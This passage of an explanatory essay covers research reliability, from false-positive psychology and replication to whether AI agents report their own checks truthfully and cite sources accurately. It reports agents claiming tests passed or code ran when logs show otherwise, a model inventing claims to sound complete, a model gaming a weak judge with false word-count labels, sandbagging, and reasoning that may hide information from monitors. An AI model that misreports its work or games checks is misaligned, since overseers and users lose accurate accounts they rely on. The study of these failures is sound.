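Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used computer simulations to show that flexibility in collecting and analyzing data can raise the false-positive rate. Under a rule that nominally allowed a rate of 5%, the actual rate was in many cases above 50%. They also ran two real experiments to show how easily a researcher could collect and report statistically significant evidence for something false.

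Bem made several choices of this kind and disclosed them in his paper. He compared erotic pictures with four other categories, looked for differences between men and women, and split participants by how easily they got bored. He also used one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction. The difference between the students' scores on erotic and other pictures had a p-value of 0.031 on that test, but about 0.06 on the more common two-tailed test, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

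None of this proves that Bem picked his analyses to suit his conclusion, and it is unclear whether flexible analysis alone could explain his results. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the chance of at least eight significant results in nine experiments is about one in three billion. At 30% it is one in 2,300, and at 60% it is 7%. So if precognition isn't real, either flexible analysis raised the false-positive rate a great deal, or the paper left out unsuccessful experiments, or the experiments had some other fault.

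The simulations also can't show how often psychologists used this freedom. *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) points out that many later articles quoted Simmons and colleagues to suggest that a high share of published findings was false. Supporting that claim would require evidence of what researchers did and of how many of their hypotheses were true.

### Ioannidis's formula

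Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, had already worked out how the share of true hypotheses affects the result. His formula is:

share of positive findings that are true = (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses that researchers in a field test. β is the chance that a study misses a real effect, and the study's power, 1 − β, is the chance that it finds one. α is the chance of a significant result when there is no effect. Bayes' rule applies as in the earlier worked example, with power in place of t, α in place of f, and R as the odds before the check.

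Suppose a field tests 100 true hypotheses and 1,000 false ones, with a statistical power of 0.5 and a significance threshold of 0.05. On average, it will get 50 true positives and 50 false positives, so half of its positive findings are true. If flexible analysis raises the false positive rate to 0.3, there will be 300 false positives and only about 14% of the positive findings will be true, even though all 350 can be reported with a p-value below 0.05.

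The 14% is slightly too low, because a researcher who keeps looking for a significant result will also find some real effects that a single test would have missed. Ioannidis accounts for this with a bias term, u, the share of otherwise negative analyses that researchers report as positive. If u raises the false-positive rate to 30%, researchers find about 63 of the real effects and about 17% of the findings are true.

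Results that pass the same significance threshold can therefore differ greatly in reliability. Ioannidis estimated that a positive result from a good, large randomised trial is true about 85% of the time if the treatment had an even chance of working. For a large exploratory study in epidemiology, in a field that tests one true relationship for every ten false ones, he put the figure at about 20%.

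Ioannidis's formula cannot establish the claim in his title. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that more claims are false than many people suspect, but called his proof partly circular. They argued that his model gives studies so little weight as evidence that even a collection of them can hardly overcome low initial odds. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the probability of a finding being true ranged from 0.1% to 85% in his examples, and that most research would probably fall below 50% even without bias. The formula is not in dispute, but its result depends on R and on the amount of bias, and readers can't learn either from published papers.

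*Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) extends the formula to show that a second study can help a great deal. In the example with α at 0.05, success in a second, independent study of the same power raises the chance that a finding is true from 50% to 91%. But if both teams are flexible enough to raise the effective α to 0.3, success raises that chance only from 14% to 22%. The paper also cites a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied at least three times, only six had replicated consistently.

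### Repeating old studies and registering new ones

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 scientists, published the results of repeating 100 psychology studies. Only 36% of the replications found statistically significant results, compared with 97% of the original studies, and the effects in the replications were on average about half as large. Von Hippel (2022) notes that some failed replications find no effect, while others find a real but smaller one.

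The 36% replication rate does not directly measure the share of original findings that were true. If the replications could detect 90% of real effects and had a 5% false-positive rate, it would imply that about 36% of the original findings were true. If they could detect only 60% of real effects, it would imply about 56%. A replication can also fail because the new team did something differently. The Harvard Gazette reported that the political scientist Gary King and other researchers published a rebuttal of the project. Even so, the original papers' 97% success rate was clearly a poor predictor of the replication results.

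One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers file their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data. In a registered report, the journal also reviews the plan and agrees in advance to publish the study, whatever the result. This removes much of the reward for finding something significant, just as paying auditors from a central fund in Gujarat removed their reward for passing a polluting factory.

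In 2021, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. The 96% is implausibly high for a record of everything psychologists tested, because even if all their hypotheses had been true, studies with a power of 80% would have supported only about 80% of them. Some of the gap may exist because researchers prefer registered reports for ideas they doubt, including other people's findings. The study counted positive results without establishing whether they were true, so it doesn't show how much more reliable a positive result in a registered report is.

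Researchers can also easily cite new norms without following them. In a retrospective on their own paper, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) quote a 2012 article from a prestigious journal. The article cited their paper to justify a small sample, on the grounds that an unnecessarily large one could have produced a false positive. A larger sample doesn't raise the false-positive rate if researchers fix its size in advance.

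### The retraction of a paper about rigour

By 2023 reformers seemed to have direct evidence that the new norms worked. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) described a six-year project in which four laboratories replicated one another's discoveries. The laboratories used large samples, preregistration and openly shared materials. Across 16 new findings, effects in the replications were on average 97% as large as in the original laboratory's confirmatory test, according to the Center for Open Science's *the reforms are working*. The centre promotes these practices, and its director, Brian Nosek, co-wrote the replication paper, as did Leif Nelson, who had helped write *False-Positive Psychology*.

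The paper claimed that the researchers had preregistered their analyses, but in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer showed that the researchers had not preregistered the ones about replicability. The project began as a test of a "decline effect", the idea that studying a phenomenon could make it weaker. The researchers found no such effect, moved most of those results to a supplement and wrote the paper about replicability instead, which is the kind of choice preregistration is supposed to expose.

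*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, quotes the retraction notice, which lists misstated hypotheses, missing preregistration, incomplete reporting and the selection of measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data". Hullman, who had reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation, also objected to its handling of the pilot studies in which the laboratories found their effects. The paper said the laboratories had preregistered all of these pilots too, but she could find only a handful of the plans, and an early draft had left preregistration of the pilots up to each laboratory. If the laboratories had put forward only effects that already looked solid, high replicability would be weak evidence about the practices that came afterwards.

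The authors admitted fault, saying, "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors" (Hill, 2024, *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*). According to Hullman, they said the journal had retracted the paper because they had mistakenly claimed to have preregistered a couple of the main analyses, but Hullman thinks there was much more misrepresentation than that. Before the retraction, Nosek had defended the paper as a proof of concept that even small effects can be highly replicable (*Brian Nosek on "Here are some ways of making your study replicable"*, 2023).

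Nosek's defence has some merit. Failed replications are not among the reasons in the notice, and 16 effects that hold up in other laboratories are a better record than the 2015 project found. But the project he was defending had no comparison group of laboratories working in the old way, so it could not show that the practices caused the result. The Center for Open Science had itself warned that a replicable finding can still be wrong, for example because the researchers misinterpreted it.

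Two reviewers had asked for more detail about the pilots, according to Hullman, but the journal still published the paper. *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), a post from before the retraction, suggests that a signal of rigour was enough for many readers and reviewers, and that the authors' reputations may have made checking seem less necessary. The project's files were public, so anyone could have looked for the preregistered plan.

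Defenders of the norm view can answer that both episodes involved bad norms, or good norms that people broke. A commentary on workplace psychology, *open science practices in iwo psychology*, gives the first answer. It expresses doubt that the field's existing norms define good research, and argues that open practices improve on them. The retraction gives this answer some support, because the critics found the problem by comparing the published paper with files its authors had shared under the new norms. Researchers used one set of norms to correct failures under another, as Longino would recommend.

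This is a good defence of criticism, but accepting it means giving up the claim that satisfying a community's norms makes a conclusion likely to be true. Psychologists in 2010 did not know which of their norms were bad. They found out largely because results that had met the norms failed when other people tested them. A new norm needs the same kind of test before anyone can say how much it improves reliability, and the evidence for open practices was weaker than it looked. One study that the commentary cites to show that these practices work is an early version of the paper by Protzko and colleagues.

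## Whether models report their own checks accurately

A model can leave three records of what it did during a long task. The first is its own account, usually the final message to the user. The second is its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act or answer. The third is a log of each search, opened file or command, kept by the harness, the software that runs the model's tools. Most readers see only the final message.

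The model writes both its reasoning and its account of what it checked, so either can describe a check that never took place. The harness logs each action as it happens, so the model ordinarily can't add an action it didn't take. In the study of file reviews described earlier, Smyth and colleagues used the log to catch models that claimed to have completely reviewed files they had never opened.

### Actions that never happened

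In April 2025, Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published its findings on a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In 71 transcripts, the model claimed to have run code on a laptop, which it does not have. These claims were not necessarily lies, because a model that learned to write from people may repeat what a person who had done the same job could truthfully say. The model also told a user that it had spent a whole weekend reading documents it had read in 36 seconds, a claim unlikely to please the user. Whatever the reason for such claims, they can mislead someone who relies on the model's account of its work.

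More recent evidence comes mostly from coding agents, because their logs are easy to collect. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' final messages with their logs in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions with real developers. Most of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median session had 59 actions, and the median final message made four claims. On average, a message referred to about 9% of what the agent had done. Leaving out most actions is reasonable, because a message that listed them all would be useless, but the reader can't tell whether the omitted actions included any tests.

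Some messages contained claims that the log did not support. In one, the agent wrote "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched the test files for text but never run a test. In another, the agent said it had created a pull request (a proposed change to shared code), but the log contained no command that would have created one.

A human reader compared 99 such claims with the logs and found support for only 36. The sample came from claims that simple matching rules had failed to connect with an action, so this result doesn't give an error rate for coding agents in general. A language model that judged the same 99 claims found support for 66, including 37 of the 63 (59%) that the human had rejected. If the human was right, a company that used this model to check its agents' reports would miss most unsupported claims of this kind.

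Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that an agent's final message tended to follow the log when the agent had followed its plan, but that the further the agent departed from its plan, the more the message resembled the plan instead. The agents had written these plans themselves, but a verification procedure is also a plan, so an agent that skips some of its steps may well report having done them.

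Serious exaggeration seems to be much rarer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents severely oversold their work in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 transcripts from Transluce. These rates come from an automated judge, and if it was as lenient as the one Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested, the true rates are higher.

Agents also often carry out their checks. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents and could read the tool calls of two, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. These two ran the tests before writing their final message in all 288 of their steps. The study confirmed only a few messages that overstated the work. In one, Codex CLI began by saying it had written both requested functions, although its code failed the only hidden test. But later in the same message, it reported that its own tests were failing because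 a software package was missing.

### Errors in the log

Logs are better evidence than final messages, but they also have faults. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 logs and found 33 that would mislead a reader. One harness, SWE-agent, produced 31 of these, mostly by omitting some of the model's tool calls. When a log omits a check that the model ran, the model's accurate report of that check can look invented.

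An accurate log can also record a faulty check. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), language models wrote tests for computer programs, and a harness ran the tests. The harness didn't supply the inputs that many of the tests needed, so those tests failed on every program, including the reference program known to work. The researchers at first counted 323 tests as invalid and later found that the harness defect had affected 282 of them. The log correctly recorded that these tests had failed, but the failures weren't evidence that the tests were faulty.

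*Hearsay* includes runs in which added software reported a failed test as passed, both to the model and in the log. A model in these runs could honestly report a pass that matched the log, even though the test had failed.

### Whether written reasoning reflects the real reasoning

Written reasoning looks like a way round these problems, because a reader can apparently watch the model do its checking. It helps only if it is faithful, meaning that the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which it can fail, each of which needs its own test:

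- The model may have settled on an answer already and then written a justification for it. Researchers test for this by planting something that sways the answer, such as a hint, and seeing whether the reasoning mentions it.
- The model may need to write the text in order to reach its answer, although the words don't describe what it is computing. Researchers change or remove parts of the text and see whether performance suffers as it should.
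- The model may hide information in its choice or order of words. Researchers reword the text without changing its apparent meaning and see whether performance drops.

The first kind of failure is the most worrying for verification because a model can easily write "I compared the figure with the source" after choosing the figure, even if it never made the comparison.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) ran a test of the second type on 16 models, removing one sentence of reasoning at a time. The tasks were school mathematics and judging whether a text was positive or negative. In general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary. Models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning relied on their sentences more. But a mode that produces long reasoning doesn't guarantee this reliance. Grok-4's reasoning mode, for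 example, did worse than its ordinary mode at judging texts. The tasks were easy, and a model may not need a sentence if another one repeats it. The results therefore show that much written reasoning is unnecessary, but not that it is false.

By autumn 2026, developers were reporting problems with their newest models, and Davies and Bearman collected these disclosures. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and signs that its reasoning was less faithful than an older model's in some situations. Astra can also do many more tasks without written reasoning, and it is much better than its predecessors at controlling what its reasoning contains. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though still legible. Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning in its tests, but less in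 its more powerful models.

Nobody can rank the three companies' models on this evidence, because the companies measure different things and a model that can disguise its reasoning won't necessarily do it. None of the companies publishes tests that cover all three kinds of failure.

Even faithful reasoning can misrepresent the world. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to reduce global poverty, partly by e-mailing charities about a tool they had built. The only charity that answered, Heifer International, explicitly turned them down. In its written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 then treated the refusal as a sign that the charity had engaged with the e-mail. This may well be how the model came to interpret the rejection as good news. The mistake appears in the reasoning, but a reader would have to see the charity's reply to recognize it.

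### Receipts and a case of invention

Sánchez (2026) argues in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* that every claim should come with a "receipt", a pointer to specific evidence that an outsider can check in an unaltered copy of the file. A citation alone doesn't qualify, because it is only a pointer that the model asserts.

He tested six models, the leading ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Zhipu, Alibaba, Google and Meta, on an archive of invented finance and insurance documents. He had the documents written for the test, so he knew where every fact came from. Each model answered 41 questions three times under two conditions. In one it had only the documents that contained the answer, and in the other it had to search the whole archive. Each time, the model had to give an answer, its confidence from 0 to 100, and a list of the files it had relied on.

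The models answered 82.9% to 89.4% of questions correctly when given only the relevant documents, and 67.5% to 80.5% when given the whole archive. Every model did worse with the whole archive, by 4 to 18 percentage points, although each made 1.6 to 3.2 times as many tool calls. With the whole archive, the models correctly answered at least 92% of the questions designed to need two linked look-ups, but between 38% and 71% of those designed to need five.

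Sánchez then audited his own grading, which weakened some of these findings. Two questions were defective. Without them, the drop in accuracy is clearly more than chance for only two of the six models, those from Alibaba and Google. The grader had also rejected some correct answers because of their phrasing. The experiment measured whether the answers were right, not whether the models were truthful about which files they used, so it bears only indirectly on self-reports.

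The paper gives more direct evidence in a separate anecdote. While preparing it, Sánchez worked with Claude Fable 5, one of the models he was testing. In a single session, the model gave him accurate tables of results and three made-up claims about the project. It misdescribed what one of his scripts did, said that the paper had no way of testing questions with many steps, and predicted what hostile reviewers would say based on a study design it hadn't looked up. The made-up claims sounded as confident as the tables.

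Sánchez noticed the fabrications because the model's account of his experiment was inconsistent, and he went back to the source documents. When he confronted the model, it replied, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." It added that these were not errors of memory and that it had invented the statements to sound complete. He could check the first part of this admission against his files, but the model's explanation of why it happened is another self-report, written after he had caught it. One session also can't show how often this happens.

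### How much stated confidence is worth

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, found that four families of open models (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) tended to state higher confidence in their wrong answers than in their right ones. They measured this with the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The four families scored between 0.28 and 0.36, where 0.5 would mean that confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

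Trap questions probably explain part of this result. Some questions were about common facts or surprising truths, such as the cube-shaped droppings of wombats, but others asked about things that sounded plausible but were made up, such as a syndrome with an invented name. Confidence was highest on the made-up items, so a test with fewer of them might well have given a less alarming result.

Sánchez's figures for newer models look different. This table covers two of them when they searched the whole archive:

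| Stated confidence | Qwen3.8-Max: answers | Right | GPT-5.6-sol: answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–59 | 10 | 0% | 0 | – |
| 60–79 | 13 | 46% | 2 | 0% |
| 80–89 | 24 | 58% | 3 | 33% |
| 90–100 | 76 | 93% | 118 | 81% |

Both models were right more often when they reported higher confidence. If we treat answers in the same row as ties, the AUC is about 0.85 for Qwen3.8-Max and 0.57 for GPT-5.6-sol. Someone who rechecked every answer with a confidence below 90 would check 47 of Qwen3.8-Max's answers and find 27 of its 32 errors. For GPT-5.6-sol, they would check only five answers and find four of its 26 errors, because it gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90 or higher.

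Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers that included a confidence score had a score of at least 80. That share falls to about half under a provisional regrading.

Mason and Anand also argue that training can't fix the problem if the supervisor sees only text. Suppose someone asks what a Dr Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study, and the model gives a plausible answer. If checking whether the study exists takes more effort than the supervisor can spare, he will reward the answer equally whether or not the study is real. The model then can't learn from training to answer when the study exists and decline when it doesn't.

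The proof covers only claims that the supervisor never checks. A supervisor who fully checks a random few, as the reformers did in Gujarat, can reward the two cases differently. Mason and Anand propose another approach, using the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words as it writes. A measure of how evenly the model spreads those probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.757. The signal reverses for invented citations, which the models produced with more certainty than real ones.

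### Paying a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to make self-reports more honest by rewarding them separately from answers. The model first answers the user as usual. It then receives an instruction to write a confession, which lists everything the answer was supposed to do, whether it did each thing, and any doubts the model has. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for its answer and receive another for admitting that it cheated.

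A model might also learn to fool the judge that grades its confessions, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth is usually easier. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the task's judge. The trick earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also have a 50% chance of working, but the model can simply point to the trick instead. If the confession judge accepts that admission more than half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average than a lie.

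OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The company reports an average false-negative rate of 4.4%, counting a false negative whenever the model breaks its instructions and then doesn't confess. On that definition, the 4.4% is a share of all runs, not just those in which the model misbehaved, so the model could have confessed in far fewer than 95.6% of the runs in which it misbehaved. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 170 of 1,000 runs and confesses in 126 of those (74%). The other 44 are 4.4% of all runs. If it misbehaved in only 50 runs and confessed in six of them (12%), the false-negative rate would also be 4.4%.

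In one experiment, a model had to write texts in which each sentence had a set number of words, such as a letter from a chef that alternated between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences regardless of their real length, and the judge missed more and more of the failures as training went on.

Although the same weak judge scored the confessions, they became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures. This is good evidence for the argument that honesty is easier. The false labels also show the problem with records of checking on a small scale, since each one gives the result of a count that the model hadn't properly made.

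Confessions fail more often when the model has made an honest mistake. According to OpenAI, almost all the misses came from real confusion, because either the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had done anything wrong. Barak and colleagues add that deliberate misbehaviour should be the easiest kind to confess, because the model can supply the evidence. But a reader of a research report has more to fear from an agent that unknowingly misread a source than from one that knowingly wrote down a false figure, if only because an agent trained to confess everything it knows could still not mention an error it hadn't noticed.

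Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doubts that the training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it, and when OpenAI's researchers examined the failed confessions, they found no deliberate omissions. Gabriel Wu, one of the researchers, then found none in the model from before the training either. Marks argues that if there was no dishonesty to remove, the training probably improved something more ordinary, such as thoroughness. He thinks this could still be valuable, but that testing honesty requires a situation in which the untrained model would lie in its confession.

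Wu answered that the word-count experiment comes close to this, because the model did learn to deceive the judge of its main answer. That reply seems fair, but the team had not repeated the experiment without the confession training, so nobody knows how much the training contributed. Marks also had results from his own group at Anthropic, which had compared ways of making models honest. The best were training against deception in general and prompts that encourage honesty. A separate channel reserved for honest statements did no better.

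In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues found that training mostly changed what the model said after misbehaving. It became more likely to say outright that it had failed an instruction, where before it had often said it was unsure. An exception was a test of sandbagging (doing badly on purpose), in which the trained model admitted that its answers were wrong but often didn't say that it had been trying to keep its score down. They also point out that because a confession follows a fixed form, it may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about, which the model's written reasoning might reveal.

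### An honest report of a false claim

The agent that opened the right image-captioning paper but reported the wrong figure could give an honest confession that didn't reveal the error. Asked to list its instructions and whether it had followed them, it would correctly say that it had opened the source. If it hadn't noticed its mistake, it would also say that it had reported the figure accurately. OpenAI's judge might not catch the error either, because it scores confessions without knowing the right answers.

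Honest reports still help readers find errors. In the worked example where a model checked only half of its 1,000 claims, an honest model would label "verified" only the 400 that had passed the strict check, and would mark the 500 it had not checked as unchecked. The same number of claims would be true, but the reader would know which were more likely to be false, because 100 of the 500 unchecked claims are false and only 20 of the 400 verified ones are. She would still need a better check to find those 20.

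## Whether cited sources make claims accurate

The reader could look for those 20 false claims by opening the sources the model cites. For a long report from a deep research agent, this is often her only practical check. But a source can expose an error only if the page exists, addresses the claim and is accurate. The agent may also have lost the connection between a claim and its page long before she reads the report.

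### How a cited report comes together

Many deep research agents divide the work among several language models. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three such open-source systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, and found much the same roles in each. A searcher reduces web pages to excerpts or summaries, a researcher turns these into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. In AI-Q, the orchestrator works from the researcher's notes, so the model that writes a sentence may never have processed the page it cites.

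Edits that each look ordinary can leave a claim unsupported by the page it cites. Suppose a web page gives a company's European sales for 2025. The searcher may leave out "European". The researcher may combine the figure with one for 2024 from another page and cite only one of the two pages. The orchestrator may then move the result to a different paragraph and attach the neighbouring sentence's link.

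Hirsch and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing each component's sentences with the material it had received. They call a sentence a hallucination if that material doesn't support it. The other errors are in citations, where a component relies on uncited material, leaves the citation out, or cites only some of the sources it used. A language model sorted the sentences, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 76% of a sample of 50, so the results are approximate.

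Errors were much more common when a component combined several pages than when it handled one at a time. In AI-Q, mistakes appeared in 3.8% of the excerpts from single pages, 62% of the sentences that summarised all the results of a search, and 71% of the sentences in the researcher's notes.

In AI-Q's final reports, only 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation had one that supported them. This rate, called citation recall, was 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, 11% in MS-Agent's and 95% in TrajectoryKit's. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

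If each failing sentence had a single error, about 13% of AI-Q's sentences would be hallucinations, compared with 8% of MS-Agent's and 88% of TrajectoryKit's. MS-Agent may hallucinate less than AI-Q even though its citations are far worse, with some pointing to its own internal notes, which readers can't open.

Hirsch and colleagues also gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original excerpts instead of the researcher's notes. On a larger set of 50 questions, the share of citations that supported their sentence rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. Recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, but the standard errors were about four points, so that gain could be due to chance.

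### Working links and unsupported facts

Onweller and colleagues applied their three tests to cited reports from 14 models. The table gives the share of citations that passed each test.

| Model | Link works | Page relevant | Facts borne out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
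| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

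Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B are open models, and each produced a properly cited report for fewer than half of the questions, so their rates are based on little data. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A reader who clicks on a few links and skims the pages would be reassured by almost any of these models but would learn little about which to prefer, since GPT-5.4 ranked second on relevance and tenth on factual accuracy.

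Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. With at most two calls, the sources GPT-5.4 cited supported 79% of its claims. That share fell to 46% with ten calls and 17% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell less, from 80% with two calls to 74% with ten and 58% with 150. For both models, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant at every limit.

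The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have too much material. This fits AI-Q, where mistakes were most common in text that combined several pages. But a model that can search only twice may also stick to a few simple facts, while one that can search 150 times may attempt detailed claims that are harder to support. The experiment controlled the number of searches but not the difficulty of the claims.

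The paper gives no citation counts for this experiment. If its percentages are simple shares of citations, the results for two tool calls could come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 (11 out of 14) and five for Claude Opus 4.6 (four out of five). GPT-5.4's later fall from 46% to 17% is better supported, because its relevance scores at those two depths, 99.0% and 99.2%, would require at least about 100 citations each. So the evidence that more searching leads to worse citations is fairly good for GPT-5.4 and weak for Claude Opus 4.6.

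### How the researchers judged the citations

A language model judged the claims in the fact test. A claim failed if the cited page contradicted it or didn't mention it, or if the model rated it uncertain, so a score of 48% doesn't mean that 52% of the claims were false. A contradicted claim should worry a reader much more than one with the wrong link, but the study doesn't separate the three kinds of failure.

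The way the software matched citations to sentences may also have lowered the scores. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it. Suppose a model writes four sentences about a merger and cites a news article for the price in the last one. The software compares all four with the article, and the first three may fail even though the citation was only for the price. A model that gives one citation per paragraph will therefore tend to score worse than one that cites every sentence. If deeper searches lead to longer passages between citations, this rule could explain part of GPT-5.4's decline.

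For the relevance test, the judge received only 5,000 characters (roughly 800 words) of each page. The paper doesn't mention such a limit for the fact test. If that test had one, a correct figure from the middle of a long annual report would have failed.

Onweller and colleagues adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often it was wrong. If it failed one in five supported claims and never passed an unsupported one, a model whose sources supported 96% of its claims would have scored 77%, the best result in the study. A lenient judge would have inflated the models' scores.

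The number of questions is unclear too. The paper describes 130, but the models' success rates in producing a cited report, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, can't come from 130 questions. These rates all fit 30 questions or a multiple of 30. Small differences between models in the table therefore mean little. The gap between relevance and factual accuracy is more convincing, because it appears for every model and is usually more than 30 points.

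### Why other studies report higher figures

*DeepResearch Bench* (2025), which supplied some of the questions for that study, reports much higher citation accuracy. In its tests, 90.2% of the citations from Perplexity's deep research agent and 81.4% of those from Google's Gemini agent were accurate. *Deep FinResearch Bench* quotes the same benchmark's figures for OpenAI's agent (78.0%) and Grok's (83.6%). These agents are older than most of the models that Onweller and colleagues tested, so greater capability is unlikely to explain their higher scores.

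Much of the difference probably comes from which claims the researchers counted. *DeepResearch Bench* used a model to extract statements together with their links. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the benchmark's citation accuracy is the percentage of citations that support their statement. A claim without a citation lowers citation recall but doesn't affect citation accuracy, so an agent could raise its accuracy score by citing only its safest claims. For example, on the same 50 questions, 87.6% of AI-Q's citations were good, but only 64.5% of the sentences that needed a citation had a good one.

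Links that nobody can check also affect the share of claims counted as supported. *Deep FinResearch Bench* found that the sources in Gemini's financial reports supported 69.6% of its claims and failed to support 17.3%. For the remaining 13.1%, the link was inaccessible or too general, or it led to a page whose content kept changing. Excluding those claims would raise Gemini's score to about 80%. Across the study's four agents, the share of supported claims ranged from 53% for Grok to 86% for OpenAI.

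All four agents did worse on numerical claims than on descriptive ones. For Grok, the sources supported 50% of the numerical claims and 62% of the rest. Most claims in a financial report are numerical, so the same agent might well score higher on a report about the history of a company. A reader deciding how far to trust a particular citation therefore faces the generality problem again.

An accuracy rate also doesn't show how many unsupported citations a report contains. *DeepResearch Bench* found an average of 31 supported citations in Perplexity's reports and 111 in Gemini's. The accuracy rates above imply that a typical Perplexity report has about three unsupported citations and a typical Gemini report has about 25.

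None of these rates measures whether the claims are true. *DREAM* (2026), another framework for evaluating research agents, therefore scores factual correctness separately from citation support.

### References that never existed

A model without web search writes references the same way it writes other text, so it can produce a plausible title for a paper that doesn't exist. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%.

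Newer models still invent references. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. In 55.4% of 24,518 responses, the model named a paper that the researchers couldn't find in any of four indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. The test may have been unusually hard, because the removed reference was itself made up in 50 of the passages, and there may have been no real paper that fitted them well.

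Claude Opus 4.8 invented references least often, in 10.2% of its responses, partly because it declined to answer 52% of the time. Declining is sensible for a model that can't look anything up. But 21% of the references it did supply were invented, and that is the relevant rate for someone who sees only those references.

The models often cited real papers with false details. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave a real paper with a working identifier about 77% of the time. In those references, Opus 4.6 listed the authors correctly 79% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 only 29%. Across all the models, the usual mistake was to get the first author right and invent the others. Some responses combined a real title with the identifier of an unrelated paper, an error that a program would miss if it tested only whether the identifier worked. For example, the identifier given for a study of the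 heart led to an article on orthodontics.

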